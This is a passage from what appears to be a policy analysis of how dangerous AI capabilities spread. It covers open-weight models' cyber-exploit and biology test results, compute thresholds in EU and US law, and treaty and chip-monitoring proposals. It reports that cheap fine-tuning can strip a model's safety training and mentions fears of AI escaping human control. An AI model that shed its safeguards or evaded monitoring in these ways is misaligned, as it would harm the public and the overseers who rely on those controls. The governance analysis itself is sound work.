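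In two later tests, cheaper models received similar help. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined the flaws into a working attack after eight hours of computation and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

The security company A Security set up web applications with 14 planted flaws each and gave every model the same 100 leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested, none of which came from Anthropic. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 81 cents per flaw, compared with $9.54 or more for the closed models.

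A Security had built the applications for this test, so V4.1 Flash can't have relied on memory of them. But it was given leads, so it didn't have to do all the searching itself. Despite its name, it also may not be small. If it is about the same size as DeepSeek's earlier V4 Flash, it has roughly 284 billion parameters.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Tests of a model as released can understate how dangerous a determined owner could make it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on security puzzles. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3.

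Both versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. In cybersecurity, it means roughly that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or automate the discovery and use of important flaws. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss would raise the biological capabilities available in open-weight models slightly at most.

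*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a biology test of practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek's updated R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same, although both have more than five times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a high-end laptop.

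OpenAI asked outside experts to review the work, including the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. One result was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting with questions that couldn't have leaked into the training data. The reviewers worked from a draft and details of the method, so their approval is weaker evidence than an independent repeat of the experiment would be.

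This is still one of the more useful tests of an open-weight model, because it covers what happens after release. But its result is dated. Open-weight models of all sizes have improved a great deal since August 2025, and anyone repeating the exercise for a bad purpose would start from a newer model.

### Virology questions

The best-known test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. In results published in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

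Those results come from frontier models. The gpt-oss comparison is the most direct evidence here about open-weight models, and it suggests that by mid-2025 these were close behind the frontier on this kind of question. A model with 117 billion parameters did as well as much larger ones, so giving practical laboratory advice may depend less on model size than recalling obscure facts does.

Many other biology results measure how readily models answer rather than how well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, so a confident wrong answer would have counted as much as a correct one. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that they refused between 5.6 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of high-risk prompts.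 Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1 percent. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) traces most refusals to filters on the companies' servers, as *CyberDualEval* did for cyberattacks.

Cyber results can't substitute for the missing biology results. According to Zhang, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its study.

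### 153 novices in a laboratory

A better test of danger is whether people with a model get further in a real laboratory than people without one. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test this. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Both groups tried a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses.

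In the group with models, 5.2 percent of people completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. The 153 people were split almost equally, so four succeeded in the first group and five in the second.

With such small numbers, the trial can't rule out a large effect. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

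Results on the individual tasks suggest that the models may have helped somewhat. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical one about 1.4-fold. This analysis was *post hoc*, meaning that they hadn't planned it before seeing the data, and the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

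If the 1.4-fold figure were right, the effect could compound over a project with several steps. A project with four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding at all four. At 70 percent per step, the chance is 24 percent, almost four times as high. This assumes that models help equally at every step and that success at one step doesn't affect the next, neither of which the trial established.

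The UK government made a stronger claim in December 2025. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The announcement doesn't include how much more often they succeed or whom they were compared with. The comparison matters because the novices in the trial who had only the internet could still watch videos and read protocols.

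### Why high scores may not help a beginner

A virology test question already contains most of what a beginner would struggle to supply. Someone has noticed that the experiment went wrong, described the important details and left out the rest. A beginner may not notice that a culture is contaminated, and so won't ask about it. Even with a perfect answer, the beginner still has to do the lab work, and may then find that a different step had failed.

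Experts who score below a model on such questions have done these steps many times, and the test doesn't measure that experience. Novices also have to judge whether the model's answers are right. Even if it is correct 90 percent of the time, they can lose weeks to errors they don't spot.

Cyberattack tests are closer to real harm than biology tests are. A model can run a program, see the error and try again within seconds, without a person doing any physical work. Real networks have defenders and surprises that simulations lack, but a model that completes an attack in a simulation has at least carried out the steps itself.

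### Capabilities by model size

The table lists the smallest open-weight model of known or roughly known size to show each ability in these tests.

| Ability | Model and total parameters | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in code selected by a person | gpt-oss-20b, 21 billion | didn't have to search |
| Laboratory troubleshooting questions, close to o3 | gpt-oss-120b, 117 billion | written test only |
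| Finding planted flaws from supplied leads | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, perhaps about 284 billion | applications built for the test |
| Turning known browser flaws into complete exploits | GLM-5.3, about 750 billion | 50 of 410 attempts |
| Completing the 32-step network attack | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | one run in ten, no defenders |

The dangerous cyber abilities have so far appeared in large open-weight models that need a server. None of these tests required a model with fewer than 40 billion parameters to search a whole program for unknown flaws or to attack a network from start to finish. The best small open-weight models now match some frontier models of mid-2025 on general benchmarks, but the laboratory trial wasn't designed to isolate the effect of small open-weight models either.

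The gap in cyber testing would be easy to fill. AISI already has the 70 tasks and the simulated network, and a model like Qwen3.8 27B costs very little to run.

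## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US rules

In the European Union and California, whether a developer must assess a model for catastrophic risks depends mostly on how much compute was used to train it. The EU has thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and California has one at 10²⁶. Phi-3-mini is below all three. DeepSeek-R1, whose release alarmed policymakers in Washington in January 2025, is below the two higher thresholds, which are the ones that carry safety duties.

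### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This definition includes no measurable threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A speech-transcription system trained with ten times that compute doesn't qualify, because it does only one task. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

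The duties at this level are light. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation. To qualify, the licence has to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Meta's Llama licence does not qualify because it requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. None of these duties requires the developer to check whether the model can help with an attack.

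Under the EU AI Act's higher threshold, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose *systemic risk*. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers who publish their model's weights are not exempt from these duties.

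Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two-week notification period can begin before the model exists. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose them since 2 August 2026. The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

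### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

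California's law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce that risk, and how they protect unreleased weights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Companies must write down their own rules and can be penalized for breaking them, but the law doesn't set a level of danger at which they have to hold a model back.

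New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. That would have included a compressed version of a large company's flagship model but not the s1 experiment, which used about seven chip-hours.

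### What counts toward the total

The same model can have different totals under different rules.

| Compute spent on | EU, 10²³ | EU, 10²⁵ | California, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | counts | counts | counts |
| Developer's own later fine-tuning | counts | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | doesn't count | counts | not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | doesn't count | doesn't count | not mentioned |
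| Training a teacher for distillation | doesn't count | doesn't count | not mentioned |

The lower EU threshold counts only computation that directly changes the model's parameters. For the higher one, the European Commission wants developers to count nearly all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including what they used to generate synthetic text they later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100.

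This matters for models like Phi-3-mini. In the earlier invented example, generating its synthetic data took almost as much compute as the training run. The two total 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the lower threshold, but the Commission doesn't count the synthetic data toward that threshold.

The exemption for public synthetic data exists because nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public text. It also lets a developer reduce its official compute total by publishing the data. The exemption for teacher models is more important. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter student from Alibaba's Qwen weights, and the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the student's cumulative total. The compute DeepSeek used to teach R1 to reason doesn't count, although the student's new ability came from that training.

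A separate rule covers fine-tuning by anyone other than the original developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. The s1 team used about 10¹⁹ FLOP to turn that model into a reasoning model, roughly 1/115,000 of the rule's threshold.

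Removing a model's safeguards also takes very little compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents paid to OpenAI, was enough to compromise a closed model's safety training. Gomes concludes that regulators don't see the modifications that matter most. The Commission has some room to respond, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the official test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's abilities or risks. But it expects few modifications to qualify at present, and someone who strips a model's safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to report the change.

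California counts a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The statute covers only developers who have used that much compute themselves or intend to, so it does not cover someone who lightly retrains another company's frontier model.

### Real models against the thresholds

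For all but three models, the next table applies the usual formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, to figures the developers have published. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train gpt-oss-120b, but it reported 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The table converts those hours into FLOP using the Commission's assumptions about chip speed (989 trillion operations per second, half of them useful). The totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI.

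| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 7.5 × 10²² | none | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10²³ | EU, 10²³ | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | EU, 10²³ | 71.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | EU, 10²³ | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | EU, 10²³ | 68 |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | EU, 10²⁵ | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | EU, 10²⁵ | 51 |
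| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | California, 10²⁶ | 88 |

The total for R1 covers only the pre-training of the model underneath it, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

Even the lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP, can include a weaker model and exclude a stronger one. Qwen3-0.6B has less than a sixth of Phi-3-mini's parameters and scores much lower on MMLU, with 53 percent for its base version compared with 69 percent for Phi-3-mini. But Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so it exceeds the threshold and Phi-3-mini doesn't. The Commission appears to have used Phi-3-mini to help choose the threshold. Its guidelines list an unnamed "Model A" with the same 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and it's the only one of their eight examples below the threshold.

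Qwen3-32B is the more serious case. It used about a third of GPT-4's estimated compute and scored 29 points higher on graduate-level science questions, yet it falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, which GPT-4 exceeds. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, but a total 30 percent higher would still be below the threshold, at 9.2 × 10²⁴. Including the compute used to generate synthetic data probably doesn't change the result. Alibaba used older Qwen models to generate trillions of the training tokens, but a 72-billion-parameter model would have had to generate about 20 trillion tokens, including discarded ones, to bring the total to 10²⁵.

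This comparison alone doesn't show that the EU is failing to regulate a dangerous model, because a science exam doesn't measure danger. GLM-5.3, which built complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, is stronger evidence. Z.ai reported that GLM-5, an earlier model of about the same size, uses 40 billion parameters per token and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which makes 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If GLM-5.3 has the same foundation, Z.ai would have had to add nearly half as much compute again in later training to reach the 10²⁵ threshold. It may have done so, since reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a lot of compute, but one of the most capable open-weight models for cyberattacks could plausibly be under the threshold.

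### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, a US executive order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU had just set its threshold at 10²⁵. Hooker argued that both thresholds depend on a stable link between compute and risk, and that no such link exists.

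Part of Hooker's evidence is that newer models keep outperforming larger, older ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B within a year of Falcon's release in 2023. By the formula, Falcon also took about five times as much training compute, so the example is evidence against compute thresholds as well as against counting parameters. Hooker attributes such reversals to better data, better designs and better training after the main run.

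She also points out that training compute leaves out what happens when someone uses the model. Letting a model reason step by step, search for documents or call other programs can improve its results without adding to the official total. For example, Qwen3-32B scores 55 percent on GPQA Diamond when it answers directly and 68 percent when it reasons first, with the same weights.

Her third objection is that researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's loss will fall as compute grows, but not which abilities will appear, so there was no scientific basis for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. She recommends thresholds that move with the models released each year, separate thresholds for specialised fields such as biology, and other measures of risk alongside compute.

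In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) reached a similar conclusion the same month by considering misuse. Kembery also described a "slipstream effect", in which building bigger frontier models could speed up the discovery of ways to make dangerous models cheaply if frontier models help with AI research.

### Heim and Koessler's defence

In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the use of compute thresholds in AI regulation. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk but argue that it's the best available first filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. In their view, tests of a model's abilities should then determine what the developer has to do, and regulators should revise the threshold as the technology changes.

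Compute is useful for this because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Compute is also a single number that is hard to reduce without making the model worse, and outsiders can estimate it from the chips involved. A small company training a modest model can see at once that the rules don't apply to it, without paying for an evaluation.

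*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to estimate training compute for complex designs and to verify training runs, including undeclared ones. For now, the EU relies largely on what developers report.

The cyber tests partly support the first-filter argument. The most alarming new abilities appeared first in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from companies with enormous compute budgets, so a regulator who looked only at the largest training runs would have found them. Hooker's examples don't contradict this, because Llama 3 overtook Falcon about seven months after Falcon's release, when Falcon was no longer at the frontier.

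But the filter catches an ability only when it is new. After evaluators find that a large model can do something dangerous, cheaper models that later learn to do it may never pass through the filter. That may be acceptable if the concern is frontier developers losing control of their most advanced systems, but it is a serious gap for nonproliferation, because the later, cheaper models are the most likely to reach a criminal.

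### Raising the threshold or lowering it

Hooker, Heim and Koessler all want thresholds that can change. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

A training-compute threshold has to rise to keep singling out the most advanced models, because developers spend more on training every year, but it has to fall to keep covering a fixed level of ability. An ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, and 10²² if it fell 10-fold.

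The Commission has already considered a threshold of 10²², though only for the light duties on general-purpose models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the final version raised the figure to 10²³. The Commission explained that the models below 10²³ in its earlier list of examples came from universities and research non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. Phi-3-mini would have been above the 10²² threshold. Requiring full risk assessments at that level would also cover a great many harmless models. Puri found a similar overlap between harmful campaigns and ordinary workloads when he looked at limits on running models.

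Hooker's proposal therefore doesn't solve the problem her examples raise. A threshold tied to each year's largest models would stay relevant to the frontier, but it would rise further above Qwen3-32B every year. Lowering the threshold would cover such models but lose the simplicity that Heim and Koessler value. No single threshold can both track the frontier and cover models like Qwen3-32B, so a law that aims to do both needs a way to cover a particular model regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

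### Designation by capability

The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Its criteria include tests of the model's abilities, the number of users, how well the model scales and which tools it can use, according to a Commission Q&A page. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a model above the threshold, and must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

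In principle, this covers models such as Qwen3-32B or GLM-5.3, because the Commission could test and designate them. Two features of the rules make that harder in practice.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". The European Commission says it doesn't read this as a fixed level, so the threshold rises as the frontier advances. A model that matches last year's frontier is as dangerous as that frontier was then, but its capabilities may no longer count as high-impact. The Commission can also designate a model for having an equivalent impact, which is a looser test. But one of the clearest signs of impact in the Act is having 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and people who download a model's weights usually don't register with its developer.

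Designation also comes late because it requires evidence about a finished model. If the developer has already published the weights by then, the duty to reduce risks covers little more than the next version. The presumption based on compute is the only part of the scheme that can apply before release without anyone testing the model.

The relative standard can help developers of older models. A company whose model is above the 10²⁵ threshold may argue that the model isn't among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. Meta could make a decent case for Llama 3.1 405B, which took five times as much compute as Qwen3-32B and scored 17 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Its argument can't rely on safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests.

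### Revenue as a second condition

California's $500 million revenue test is meant to spare start-ups and universities the cost of publishing and maintaining a framework, on the assumption that only rich companies will train the most capable models. The test is even easier to apply than a compute threshold, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete.

The revenue threshold doesn't extend the law to small models, because it applies on top of the compute threshold. Microsoft earns far more than $500 million a year, but that doesn't bring Phi-3-mini within the law. A law that used revenue instead of compute could require Microsoft to assess every model it released, including small ones. It still wouldn't cover a poorly funded developer with a very efficient model, or people who retrain open weights at home.

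California expects to revise its definitions. The state's Department of Technology reviews them each year and can recommend changes, which the legislature then has to pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the definitions as "to be updated annually" is therefore a little too strong.

### The export control on model weights

The EU and state laws regulate developers. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the first US export controls on the weights of general-purpose AI models. The controls were part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which was best known for limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

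A country that couldn't train a frontier model because of chip controls might instead obtain a finished one, so the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could move these weights more freely if they met security conditions. Using a model over the internet didn't count as exporting its weights, so the rule wouldn't have stopped the kind of distillation that Anthropic and OpenAI later complained about.

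Open-weight models were exempt at any size. US export law generally doesn't control information that is already public, and the department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at that point. The largest known open-weight training run at the time, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, used well under 10²⁶ operations in any case.

The exemption also affected closed models. The department said that it would not control a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model's training compute exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Restricting such a model would achieve little, because anyone could download a better one. In effect, the threshold would rise as open models improved.

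How quickly the threshold rose would depend on how officials compared the models. If they compared training compute, it would not rise until someone published an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would rise much sooner if they compared abilities. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier in general and six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so the control on any one closed model might have lasted less than a year. That could still be valuable if defenders used the time to fix the flaws the model could find. But the rule could only delay the spread of an ability, and the length of the delay would depend on when developers published comparable open models.

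The control never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. These complaints were mainly about chip sales and did not address whether controlling the weights of closed models would have worked.

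In guidance issued the same day, the department warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls, and described the risks of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. The guidance included no new control on weights. Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, on the grounds that other countries would otherwise build on Chinese ones.

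The Commerce Department has since loosened the chip controls in one respect that matters for running models. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Six H200s have enough memory to hold GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight.

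## Proposals for responding: limits on development, and preparation before capabilities spread

Governments could try to stop cheap models from catching up with the frontier, or they could use the time before that happens to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of how much time they have, based on two effects of cheaper training.

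The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a better model every year. This helps the largest developers too, so they tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and stay ahead while older abilities spread.

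### How long a smaller developer has to wait

In a hypothetical example, training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, and the requirement falls 10-fold each year. A leading company that can use 10²⁶ FLOP can train such a model after one year, a smaller company with 10²⁴ FLOP after three, and a research group with 10²³ FLOP after four. By then, the leading company can train a model that would have taken 10³⁰ FLOP at the start. It is as far ahead of the research group as before, but the research group now has the dangerous ability too.

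The wait depends on the gap in compute and the rate at which the requirement falls:

delay in years = ln(leader's compute / smaller developer's compute) / ln(yearly fall)

The table gives the delay for a developer with a thousandth of the leader's resources, across the range of published efficiency estimates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | A thousandth of the compute | A thousandth of the money |
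|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

The times in the last column are shorter because chips also improve. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Kembery quotes a projection that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability will fall about a thousandfold within five years, which is close to the 4.8 years in the top row.

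Leading developers can lengthen the time smaller developers take to catch up by spending more on compute. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months after 2010, or fourfold a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, each fourfold increase that a smaller developer can't match adds about seven months to its wait for the next capability. Leading developers also keep their methods to themselves, so others may not benefit from all their progress. OpenAI, for example, published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4 in 2023.

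### Ways around the wait

These delays apply to someone who trains a model from scratch, and few people would do that if they could download one. Pilz and colleagues treat open release and theft as exceptions to their model, but for nonproliferation these are closer to the normal case. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability, rather than three years, because companies with large budgets publish their weights.

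Distillation is another shortcut that the delay formula leaves out, since projects like s1 build on models that larger companies have already paid to train.

The largest developers also may not be first in every field. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousand times less than GPT-3. A specialised biology model could therefore be dangerous and need so little compute that smaller developers could build one without delay. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they acknowledge this exception.

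### Stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the MMLU test, proposed a strategy with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale. It relies on deterrence between rival states, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project through covert cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. For terrorists and other rogue actors, they propose nonproliferation through tracking advanced chips, guarding weights against theft, and building safeguards into models.

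Deterrence requires a target that can be found, and a criminal group that rents a server for a week is much harder to find than a large data centre. The strategy therefore relies on nonproliferation to stop the actors most likely to use small or downloaded models. But guarding chips and weights does little once a developer has published a capable model that runs on modest hardware.

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a model with dangerous capabilities. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it, so once the model exists, a government has to monitor every small cluster in the world that could hold it. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves copies and intermediate versions on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival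 state that all of them are gone.

Efficiency gains are one of fifteen ways Barnett thinks governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Others include chip smuggling, public dependence on AI, and war between the United States and China. He rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods. Researchers would still know the better algorithms even if a government closed their data centres.

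*The Closing Window* recommends five early steps: tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, following what models can do, and starting diplomacy with rivals. These steps would make it possible to stop AI development later, without stopping it now.

Barnett advises governments to act early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. This is a reasonable argument for steps that impose little burden, such as reporting rules. It is not enough to justify more burdensome steps, because the same uncertainty could be used to argue for acting at almost any date.

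### What an agreement would forbid

The restrictions Barnett wants to keep possible come from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The limits are so strict because Scher and colleagues mainly fear that AI far more capable than people would escape human control and cause human extinction. They regard protection against misuse as a further benefit.

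| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the draft | Existing models of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | no approval needed | – |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | approval and monitoring | Phi-3-mini, Chinchilla |
| Above 10²⁴ | prohibited | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-32B |

People could keep using existing models, but a company would need permission to train a new one with as much compute as Phi-3-mini, and nobody could train one with as much as Qwen3-32B. The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

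The draft also bans unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, 16 H100s take about two weeks to do 10²² operations and four years to do 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would currently be a very slow way to break the upper limit.

Continued research would shorten a training run that takes a cluster four years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell 3-fold a year, then after two years the same cluster could match that run in a little over five months. At 10-fold a year, it would need two weeks. Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement has to restrict research as well as training, because otherwise monitors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters until they reached home computers. They doubt this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable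 in any case.

Sudden advances could also undermine limits on compute. By one cited estimate, the Transformer alone improved efficiency 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress at once. A completely different way of building AI might arrive without warning and need so little compute that the limits would be useless.

The research ban would cover work on more capable general-purpose models and work that would help people avoid monitoring, such as research on *distributed training*, which spreads one training run over many separate sites. The draft makes exceptions for specific applications, such as self-driving cars. Separating banned research from permitted research would be hard. A method that lets a hospital's model run on cheaper hardware could also help someone train a dangerous model on a small cluster, and its inventor may not know which use will matter more.

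### Finding hidden chips and hidden research

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to find out. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which requires no new technology but requires permission to enter. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to each chip and time its responses. Signals take time to travel, so a quick response means that the chip is near the server. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses.

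Next, inspectors would have to check that known chips aren't training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would let a group send hundreds of thousands of tokens of text each second, enough to serve many users. But groups that train a model together must keep exchanging adjustments to its parameters. For a 30-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter, one full exchange is 60 GB and would take nearly 17 hours.

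This method works much better against large models than against efficient small ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and slow connections to chips outside the group. If these were H100s, the group could do 10²⁴ operations in about six months without any outside connection. Distributed training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the limit further. Most of the verification methods in their review also need years of development.

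Research is harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in three days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

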